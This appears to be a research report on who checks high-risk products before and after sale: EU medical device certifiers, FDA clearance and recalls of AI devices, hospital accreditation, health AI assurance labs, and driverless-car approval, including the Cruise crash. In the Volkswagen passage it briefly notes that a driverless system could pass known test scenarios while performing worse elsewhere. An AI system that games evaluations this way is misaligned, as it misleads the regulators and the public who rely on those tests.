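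Schmitt lost in Germany that June, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent towards other women. The cost to a certifier of issuing a certificate carelessly, L in the inequality, therefore depended on which country's courts heard the claim. The EU ruling also gave notified bodies an incentive not to look for evidence of problems, because finding it could trigger their duty to investigate.

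### What Europe changed in 2017

The EU began tightening supervision in 2013 and adopted a new Medical Device Regulation in 2017. At least once every five years, notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer they supervise, in addition to their regular audits. During these visits they test a sample of products against the approved design. Generally, nobody may lead the audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

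The regulation also makes auditor shopping harder. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must tell a new one if another has refused it or if it withdrew an earlier application. Governments also face more scrutiny when they designate notified bodies. A national authority could previously do this alone, so a weak authority could approve certifiers whose certificates were then valid across the EU. Now experts from the Commission and other member states join in assessing each candidate.

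Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body. The reform raised the chance that someone would discover a bad certificate but did little to weaken the notified body's financial incentive to keep its clients happy.

The regulation also created a shortage of certifiers. Many notified bodies took years to qualify under the new rules, and some never applied. *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification* (Gemmell, 2026) describes backlogs, unpredictable delays and high costs that have affected patients' access to some devices. Gemmell works for InnoScot Health, which helps people in Scotland's health service develop new products, so she sees the system from the applicant's side. The regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to replace certificates issued under the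 old rules. Some devices that passed the weaker checks can therefore stay on sale more than ten years after the EU decided those checks were inadequate.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the regulation. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the plan would end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates, make notified bodies' timetables more predictable and relax the risk classification of some devices. The European Parliament's health committee has kept most of the plan (RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). In early December 2026 the proposal was not yet law.

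### When the EU AI Act requires an outside check

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main safety requirements to "high-risk" systems. The developer of such a system, which the Act calls the provider, must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records, and design it so that people can oversee it. Before sale, either the developer or a notified body, depending on the system, must confirm that the system meets these requirements. The Act calls this step conformity assessment.

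| Type of high-risk AI | Who checks it before sale | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| AI in products that already need an outside check, including most medical AI | A notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider if it fully applies the EU's recognised standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, emergency triage, and safety systems for water and electricity | The provider | 2 December 2027 |

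Medical AI falls in the first row because of how the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation work together. Under the AI Act, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if the Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body to assess it. That regulation places software in class IIa or higher if it supplies information for diagnosis or treatment, and a notified body must assess every device in these classes. If a wrong decision based on the software could kill someone or do irreversible harm, the software belongs in class III, the highest. The same notified body also checks the AI Act's requirements, so the manufacturer needn't hire a second one. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate duties and a voluntary code.

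The Act relied on existing product laws, so it doesn't consistently require outside checks for the systems that could kill the most people. Software that helps a radiologist find tumours must be assessed by a notified body, but the provider of a safety component for a city's water supply may assess its own software, even though that software is also high-risk.

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in products. The EU postponed both dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason was that companies needed technical standards and guidance before they could comply. During the delay, the device rules still require a notified body to check medical AI, but that body need not yet check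 the AI Act's requirements, such as those on training data.

Medical AI might never come fully under these requirements. The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework for it, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm. Manufacturers could then avoid two overlapping sets of rules. In September 2026 the association of Germany's TÜV certifiers warned that the change could take medical devices out of the AI Act altogether (TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026)). Its members earn money from certification, so the warning deserves some scepticism. Notified bodies would still assess the devices, so the dispute is mainly about what they would have to check.

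### AI devices that the FDA has cleared

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, and none used generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Most AI devices analyze medical images, and nearly all reached the market through the 510(k) route.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public documents for the 903 devices on the list in August 2024. The documents reported a study of clinical performance for 505 devices (56%). For 218 devices (24%), they stated that nobody had done such a study, and for the other 180 they did not specify. Only 53 of the 505 studies were clearly prospective or randomised. At least 193 were retrospective, meaning that researchers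 tested the software on data from past patients. About half of the documents that reported a study did not describe its design.

Fewer still had tested whether patients did better. By December 2025 the FDA's list had grown to 1,357 devices. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of them to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. The researchers searched for trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any that weren't linked. Even if they missed many, trials of this kind are rare. A test on stored scans can show that software finds tumours, but not whether doctors make better decisions with it.

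In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

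AI devices seem to fail sooner than other devices, but not much more often in the long run. In the data that Lee and colleagues used, 3.4% of AI devices were recalled within one year and 8.2% within five. According to Maisel, the figures for all 510(k) devices cleared between 2003 and 2009 were 1.6% and 7.4%. The comparison is rough because the periods differ. Better testing before sale has a fair chance of catching faults that appear within months.

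Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the FDA could not confirm the study's numbers.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues used, suggests the link is weaker. Of these devices, 43 had been recalled. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study and 7.8% for those without. But it was also 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for this and other differences, the researchers estimated a typical device's risk of recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, with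 heavily overlapping margins of error. Clinical testing probably prevents some recalls, but we can't tell how many from these two studies.

Ren and colleagues also found that the most common problem among recalled devices was that people had not used the software as the manufacturer expected. Boeing similarly misjudged how pilots would respond to MCAS. A government reviewer or paid certifier who only reads test results on stored scans is unlikely to notice such a problem.

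The FDA's staff don't need manufacturers' business, yet they cleared more than 200 AI devices documented as having no clinical study. In most cases they were applying the law as written, since a 510(k) applicant has to show that its device is similar to an older one, which may also have had little clinical testing. An independent reviewer can prevent a company from buying a favourable judgement, but can't make up for a standard that is too low. Clearance also provides little information about how a device will perform with a particular hospital's scanners and patients, which is one reason hospitals need their own checks.

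Researchers could count these gaps because the FDA publishes its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* and a summary of most decisions. The list is incomplete, but Europe has no public list of certified medical AI, as Windecker and colleagues point out. Therefore, nobody outside the notified bodies can work out how many of Europe's AI devices went on sale without a clinical study.

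## Hospital inspection and health AI: private accreditors checked by government inspectors

Hospitals need an outside check to receive payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. A hospital can choose to have a state agency inspect it on the government's behalf or pay a private accreditor to do so. For decades, state inspectors also re-inspected some accredited hospitals to see what the accreditor had missed. These repeat inspections provide a nearly direct comparison between purchased audits and government inspection.

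### Two ways to qualify for Medicare

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sets health and safety conditions for hospitals. If an approved accreditor finds that a hospital meets them, CMS "deems" the hospital compliant and the state does not inspect it routinely. In the year to September 2021, 3,503 of 4,272 hospitals (82%) had this deemed status, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). The Joint Commission accredited about five in six of those 3,503. It has three smaller rivals, so a hospital that dislikes its accreditor can switch to another.

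Private accreditation has grown partly because public inspectors are short of time. State agencies give a new facility low priority if an accreditor could inspect it instead, so many new facilities pay for accreditation to get into Medicare faster.

Accreditors turn down few hospitals. In the same year, the Joint Commission carried out 35 first inspections and 878 renewals and denied accreditation to four hospitals. DNV, a rival, carried out 42 first inspections and 125 renewals and denied 13. First inspections, in which any serious fault must lead to a denial, made up a larger share of DNV's total, so its higher denial rate may not mean that it is stricter. CMS has found that accreditors sometimes classify faults as less serious than their own inspectors' notes justify, which keeps denials down.

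### What state inspectors found when they went back

In 1972, Congress ordered checks on the Joint Commission's hospital inspections. Under the procedure CMS used until 2020, a state team fully inspected the hospital within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found. This was much like a back-check in Gujarat, except that the team inspected a whole hospital instead of measuring smoke.

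CMS then looked at the "condition-level" deficiencies in the state team's report. These are faults that substantially limit a hospital's ability to provide adequate care or that endanger patients. If the accreditor had recorded nothing comparable, even as a lesser fault, CMS counted the deficiency as missed. It summed up the results as a disparity rate:

disparity rate = inspections in which the accreditor missed a serious deficiency ÷ all repeat inspections

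| Facilities and fiscal year | Repeat inspections | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor had missed at least one | Disparity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, 2019 | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% |
| Hospitals, 2020 (to 4 March) | 40 | 19 | 18 | 45% |
| Outpatient surgery centres, 2019 | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% |
| Home health agencies, 2019 | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% |

The hospital rate was 47% in 2018, based on the five-point fall that CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026) reports for 2019.

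The disparity rate is misleading for comparing accreditors' inspections of home health agencies and hospitals. It is much lower for agencies because state inspectors found serious deficiencies at few of them, so accreditors had few to miss. Where state inspectors did find serious deficiencies, accreditors missed at least one at seven of eight agencies and, over the two years, at 60 of 67 hospitals. These counts are harsh in one respect, because an accreditor that found three of four serious deficiencies is still counted as missing one.

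The two visits took place up to 60 days apart, and CMS assumed that whatever the state team found had been there all along. Some faults could have appeared in between, but hospitals could also have fixed others, which would make accreditors look better. According to Plunkett's *2020 Report to Congress*, CMS's concerns centred on faults in buildings, though accreditors also missed problems with fire safety, infection control and patients' rights. Building faults, such as a wall that would not stop a fire, were probably there at both visits, so timing is a weak excuse for missing them.

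The difference in methods is harder to dismiss, because accreditors have used their own standards and procedures, and two teams can judge the same fault differently. The disparity rate also leaves out serious faults that the accreditor found and the state team did not. CMS did not use a second state team, so it could not measure how often government inspectors disagree with each other, and it warns that a high rate doesn't necessarily mean an accreditor performed badly. The figures are good evidence that many accredited hospitals had serious deficiencies their accreditor had not recorded, but weaker evidence that the accreditors' dependence on fees was the cause.

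The checks were also too rare to put much pressure on accreditors. State teams repeated about 7% of hospital inspections in 2019. If p in the earlier inequality is 0.07 at most, the penalty for a lenient report has to be more than 14 times the value of the client's business. But the immediate consequences fell on the hospital, which the state supervised until it corrected the faults. CMS can refuse to renew an accreditor's approval, which lasts six years at most, but if it refused the Joint Commission, it would have to find new inspectors for about 2,900 hospitals. In 2004 the GAO, Congress's audit agency, asked CMS to use the repeat inspections to estimate how accredited hospitals were performing overall. CMS replied that the sample was too small and that it had no money to enlarge it.

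CMS also used to score accreditors on tasks such as sending complete letters and keeping a database up to date. Their averages were above 90% on most measures, but CMS later acknowledged that the scores did not assess how well accreditors inspected.

CMS suspended the repeat inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and had not resumed them when it issued a new rule on accreditors in June 2026. Under that rule, which takes effect in June 2027, government staff will accompany accreditors' teams and grade how they work. CMS (2026) calls the result a "process disparity rate". CMS tried this approach at 30 facilities in 2019 and resumed it in fiscal year 2024. The approach spares hospitals a second inspection and removes the 60-day gap. But accreditors' inspectors will probably take more care with a government observer beside them, as accountants did on audits they knew their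 firm would check. Observers can tell whether a team looks in the right places, but they can't find out what it misses on inspections they don't attend.

### How patients fared

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. The study covered 4.2 million admissions of Medicare patients aged 65 and over in 2014, for 15 common illnesses and six types of surgery. It compared hospitals within the same region and adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for hospital features such as size and whether the hospital taught medical students.

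| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, illnesses | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, illnesses | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Accredited hospitals had significantly fewer readmissions for illnesses, and patients rated state-inspected hospitals significantly higher. The difference in deaths from illnesses had a p-value of 0.03, but Lam and colleagues had set a stricter threshold of 0.0125 because they were making four main comparisons. They therefore cautiously concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. The result is uncertain, and the difference of four deaths per 1,000 patients would matter a great deal if accreditation had caused it.

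An observational study can't establish that. Hospitals chose their inspectors, and the state-inspected ones, which treated only 4% of the patients, were more often small, rural and without an intensive care unit. Adjusting for size and location may not remove differences in funding or staffing. The study also included no uninspected hospitals, so similar results could mean that both kinds of inspection work or that neither has much effect. Death rates also miss some dangers, such as a faulty fire door in a hospital that hasn't had a fire.

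Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is designed to improve. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, reports more favourable results. Of its 24 studies of patients' outcomes, 15 found a benefit, five found no benefit and none found overall harm. But some of the positive studies compared hospitals that met accreditation standards well with hospitals that met them poorly. Those studies suggest that the standards are related to good care, but not that private accreditors apply them better than state inspectors would.

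The choice of accreditor seems to make little difference to patients. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compares hospitals accredited by DNV and the Joint Commission on 24 measures. Only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, in the Joint Commission's favour. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 comparisons.

### Accreditors that also sell advice

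Some accreditors run consulting businesses that advise the hospitals they inspect. For a fee, they may stage a mock inspection and tell the hospital what to fix before the real one. In 2017 The Wall Street Journal drew attention to the possible conflict of interest, and the following year CMS asked for comments on it.

About half of the 128 responses came from commenters who saw no conflict, mostly accreditors and the facilities that used their advice. They argued that accreditors understood Medicare's conditions unusually well and that their advice made care safer. Critics replied that an accreditor could overlook a client's faults to make its advice look effective, or exaggerate them to sell more advice. Many defenders also believed that CMS already had a policy requiring accreditors to keep their accrediting and advisory businesses apart, but CMS said it had no such policy.

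In February 2024 CMS proposed to ban accreditors from giving a facility paid advice before its first inspection, in the 12 months before a renewal, or in response to a complaint. Some commenters argued that CMS had no legal authority over accreditors' other business. The final rule of June 2026 restricts accreditors' paid consulting, including when they may run mock inspections. It also bars an accreditor's staff from inspecting facilities where they work or have a financial interest. CMS had recently come across two inspectors who also worked for facilities that were being accredited by the organisation they inspected for.

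The rule also defines an unannounced inspection, because some accreditors had warned facilities in advance or let them rule out certain dates. ACHC, itself an accreditor, plays down the changes in *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), saying CMS had already told accreditors about nearly all of them. Like the Sarbanes-Oxley Act for accountants, the rule limits what else accreditors can sell but leaves facilities to choose and pay their accreditors.

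### The plan for AI assurance labs

Hospitals face a similar choice about who should check the AI they buy. In late 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, proposed a national network of private "assurance labs" to test AI products before hospitals bought them. Brian Anderson, the doctor who heads CHAI, spoke of about 30 labs around the country, so that the tests would cover different kinds of patients. Biden administration officials backed the idea because the FDA was short of staff, and two senior health officials joined CHAI's board as nonvoting members, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

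CHAI's members included Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Startups and their investors, who had not taken part in the planning, soon objected to a testing system led by large companies and health systems (Reader, 2024). They feared that established companies would control which rivals could enter the market. In May 2024 Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican member of Congress, said the labs showed signs of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its own regulation (Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*). The two officials left the board that July.

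At a meeting in October 2024, CHAI's members were still asking who the labs' main customers would be, who would pay for the tests and how the labs would disclose conflicts of interest. If developers had paid, the labs would have had much the same incentives as Europe's notified bodies. Hospitals would have had more reason to want strict tests, but many could not have afforded them. CHAI's own finances raised a similar problem, because some startups agreed to share revenue with it instead of paying a membership fee.

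The plan collapsed in early 2025. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that one of the country's best-funded hospitals was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models. He concluded that hospitals wanted help monitoring AI after buying it more than they wanted tests beforehand. CHAI began recommending companies that provide such help, and in early 2026 it told them to stop describing themselves as certified by CHAI. Accounts differ on how far the labs got, since Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reports that CHAI certified two.

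The health department's new leaders attacked CHAI in October 2025, months after CHAI had dropped the plan. Jim O'Neill, then the deputy secretary, and Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, wrote that the government would not make taxpayers fund assurance labs or let CHAI act as an unofficial regulator (Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*). They likened CHAI's role to putting Boeing in charge of airline safety. The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX came close to that arrangement. O'Neill also called CHAI a potential "cartel". Anderson answered that its 3,000 members included startups and smaller providers (KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won’t Squeeze Out The Startups*). Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the attack.

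O'Neill and Makary reasonably worried about developers shaping the tests of their own products, but their article proposed no other outside test that hospitals could rely on when buying AI.

### What hospitals can use now

In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced it would work with CHAI on guidance and a certification programme. Their first guidance, published that September, recommended that hospitals adopt AI policies, test tools locally and monitor them in use. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that this guidance was not binding.

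The Joint Commission launched the voluntary certification in June 2026. It covers how a hospital governs its AI, manages data, reduces risk and bias, monitors performance and trains staff. It does not certify AI products (Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). The hospital remains responsible for checking its AI, and the Joint Commission reviews whether its process for doing so is sound. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, was the first to earn the certificate. URAC, another accreditor, awarded its first health AI accreditations to three companies in August 2026 (Pennic 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*).

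The government oversees accreditors only for the programmes that CMS has approved for Medicare. The AI certification is not one of them, so it lacks even the limited checks that apply to ordinary hospital accreditation.

Two smaller projects come closer to the original labs. In May 2025 CHAI announced a partnership with BeeKeeper AI, which runs different developers' heart-failure algorithms on patient records from two medical schools. The records have no names attached, and the tests run inside a secure system. The tests could show a hospital how rival products perform on the same patients, which neither certificate does. The American Heart Association is setting up a similar lab with Dandelion Health for heart disease and related conditions.

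## Driverless cars: self-certification, permits and type approval

Unlike a hospital, which can decline to buy an untested AI product, pedestrians can't choose which cars use the street. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, and governments disagree about who should check the cars before they go on the road. The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles and looks for defects afterwards, though some states also require a permit. In Europe, an authority must approve the design before the car goes on sale.

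### Who checks a car before it drives

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes America's vehicle safety standards, and each manufacturer declares that its cars meet them. NHTSA does not approve models before sale, but it tests some cars later, investigates possible defects and can order a recall. Manufacturers have even more control than Boeing had under American aviation rules, since nobody checks the design on the government's behalf.

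The standards cover parts such as brakes and mirrors, but none sets a performance level for software that does all the driving. According to NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), a car that meets the standards can generally carry such software without the agency's approval. A company needs an exemption only if the car departs from a standard, for instance by having no brake pedal. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the pedal requirement for driverless cars without manual controls, while keeping the same stopping distances, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

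States can add their own conditions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The DMV relies largely on the company's documents and declarations, but it can suspend a permit or limit where and when a car drives itself. For example, it allowed one Mercedes-Benz system only on highways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles an hour.

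European type approval checks driverless cars mainly before they are sold. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a driverless car must be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning it must be no more dangerous than a human-driven vehicle doing a comparable job. The manufacturer supplies documents and test results, and a national approval authority or its "technical service" assesses them. Technical services are often private testing companies that the authority designates and the manufacturer pays, so type approval can have the same weakness as Europe's certification of medical devices.

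Volkswagen's diesel cars showed how an approval test can fail when the product is partly software. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls, but the cars emitted far more on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. European authorities and the US Environmental Protection Agency, which certifies emissions itself, had approved them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. The EU has since given the European Commission power to test cars already on the market and to fine manufacturers. A driverless system could likewise do well in the scenarios an authority is known to use and badly elsewhere, even if its developer didn't intend to cheat.

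Europe's scheme for driverless vehicles also limited registrations to 1,500 of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) was a step towards lifting that limit, starting with cars that park themselves at no more than 30 kilometres an hour.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, which also hit her. The human driver fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled. Its software misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, so the car pulled forward to get out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived.

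By the next morning, Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging, and more than 100 employees had heard about it before the company met city, state and federal officials that day. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. Cruise did discuss the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments, and it sent NHTSA the full video within hours. Cruise showed journalists a version that ended just before its car hit the woman.

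This account comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, attached to Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024). The lawyers concluded that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. It accused the company of failing to disclose that the car had moved again and of playing only part of the video. The DMV said it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise's employees insisted they had played or tried to play the full video, and a forensic review could not determine which version the DMV saw.

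### What the purchased investigations found

Cruise and GM hired Quinn Emanuel the day after the suspension. An engineering firm, Exponent, investigated the technical cause and confirmed that the software had misjudged the collision. Exponent said an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise gave Quinn Emanuel the access a regulator would want, letting it see any document and speak to any employee. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. They criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to its regulators, as Fortune (2024) reported. By the time the report came out in January 2024, Cruise's chief executive had resigned, and the company had dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report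 on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

A company that pays for an investigation usually hopes for a mild report, but Cruise needed its permit back, and a mild report was unlikely to persuade the DMV. The lawyers also reported to the boards of Cruise and GM, not to the managers who had briefed the regulators. These circumstances probably made the report more candid, but neither applies to a developer that buys a routine audit when nothing has gone wrong.

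The clients still shaped what the investigation covered. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the officials who said Cruise had misled them, and it left assessing the cars' safety to engineers. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith (2024) noted that the firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not cover those at GM, which was also a client. Even with so much access, the lawyers could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff had seen that evening (Fortune, 2024).

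The most important difference between the purchased investigation and the official ones concerned intent. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired, wrote that the evidence reviewed so far "does not establish" that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators, as quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The two outcomes don't directly contradict each other, because the lawyers had qualified their conclusion and the prosecutors' case ended in an agreement without a trial. Still, someone who relied only on the company's investigators would have formed a more favorable view of its conduct.

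The public might not have seen the report if regulators had not been involved. Quinn Emanuel had marked it privileged and confidential, but thirteen days before its release, a judge at the Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to attach a copy to a settlement filing.

### A voluntary federal programme that few companies wanted

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a national programme that would be voluntary even for companies whose cars had no driver to take over. Companies that joined would submit their driverless vehicles for review, report regularly on the vehicles' performance, and let NHTSA publish much of the information. In return, they could use a new route to exemptions and would gain some public credibility.

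Each applicant would have needed an independent assessment of its "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. For example, a company might claim that its car can handle rain in Phoenix, and support this with simulations, track tests and records of supervised driving. The assessor would have decided whether the evidence supported the claim and whether the company had overlooked any hazards. NHTSA listed nine aspects of the safety case to examine, including how the car avoids crashes and whether the simulation software was accurate. The assessor would also have looked at the organisation, for instance whether managers discouraged employees from reporting problems.

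The company would still have hired the assessor, but NHTSA planned safeguards against the conflict of interest this creates. It would have rejected an assessor that had a financial stake in the applicant or whose fee depended on the result. Applicants would have had to disclose any other assessments they had started on the same subjects, including those they had ended early, so they could not hide having dropped a critical assessor. Assessors would have had to report any limits on their access, and NHTSA could have spoken to them freely. Even a good assessment would not have guaranteed admission.

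These rules would have made auditor shopping riskier while still letting the company choose its auditor. They are more thorough than most of the safeguards in medical device certification, and a government could add them to a required audit at little cost.

NHTSA never tried the independent assessments. It withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, mainly because it expected few companies to join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, had warned that for most applicants the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit. Some commenters had also objected to the assessments. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the programme to be compulsory, Crowell & Moring reported. The carmakers' forecast was plausible because companies could already put cars on the road without joining. Companies need a reason to join a voluntary audit, and public credibility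 was evidently not enough.

NHTSA may yet set its own requirements. Its plans for 2026 included an early step towards a rule on assessing how well driverless systems perform, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over driverless vehicles and replace varying state rules with a federal framework.

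### The United Nations rules and Britain's Act

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says manufacturers must have audited safety management systems, show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring them in use. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human and record data that investigators can examine.

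A safety management system is a company's procedures for finding and dealing with hazards, from design to retirement. The rules call for regular internal and external audits of it. Regulators can also ask for demonstrations or further tests, but the rules set few numerical pass-or-fail limits (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely less on strict tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring (minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). This approach suits software that will meet situations no test designer has imagined, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever reads the safety case.

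The forum adopted two versions because countries approve cars differently. One is a technical regulation that also suits countries with self-certification. The United States helped to write it, but it does not change American law unless the government adopts it through its own procedures, which Sidley thinks almost certainly won't happen. The other is a regulation for countries that use type approval, and it was not yet in force in December 2026. Countries have six months from 30 July to object, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), so the regulation should take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

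Countries that apply the second version will recognise one another's approvals. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements for an authority's competence also applied to authorities that only accept approvals from abroad. Britain's representative answered that they applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). That makes sense, but a manufacturer could seek approval from the most lenient competent authority and then sell in many countries. Europe's medical device makers had a similar opportunity before 2017. Manufacturers have more reason to do this when approval depends on judging a safety case than when it depends on a brake test, because authorities can judge the same case differently without breaking the rules.

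Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of May 2024 goes further in making companies legally responsible. Besides ordinary type approval, a self-driving car will need authorisation from the government, which must be satisfied that the car can drive safely and legally by itself. The Act's stated aim is for such cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company will be legally answerable for how each authorised car drives itself, and a person in the driving seat will not be liable for it.

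The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from the government or give it false information, with a more serious offence if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Senior managers can be liable too. Under such a law, Cruise and its managers would have faced far greater legal risk for the company's silence in its meetings. Most of this has yet to take effect. In 2025 the government said it would bring in the full system in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026.

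### How safe the cars have been

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published the most evidence. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Serious crashes were rare in both groups, so the 85% figure has a wide margin of error, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

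A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead. Waymo faced two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, while human drivers would have generated about 26. The study is a useful second measure because Swiss Re supplied the human baseline, but Waymo staff again co-wrote it.

Outsiders have done less research. In 2024 Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida compared records of 2,100 crashes involving automated vehicles with about 35,000 involving human drivers. They concluded that automation was safer in most situations but more dangerous at dawn and dusk and when turning. Their sample mixed driverless cars with cars that only assist a driver, and they did not know how far each group had travelled, so the study neither confirms nor refutes Waymo's figures.

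Much of this research depends on crash reports that NHTSA has required since 2021. Under its Standing General Order, companies must report certain crashes involving driverless systems or advanced driver assistance, and the agency publishes the data, so anyone can check Waymo's count of crashes. But the mileage comes from the company, and estimating the human crash rate involves several judgements, such as how many minor crashes people never report to the police. Companies also write their own crash reports, and Cruise's false report shows why someone has to be able to check them. In 2025 NHTSA narrowed the order and gave companies more time to report. In 2026 it sought to renew the order for three years in this lighter form, which it said focused on information critical to safety.

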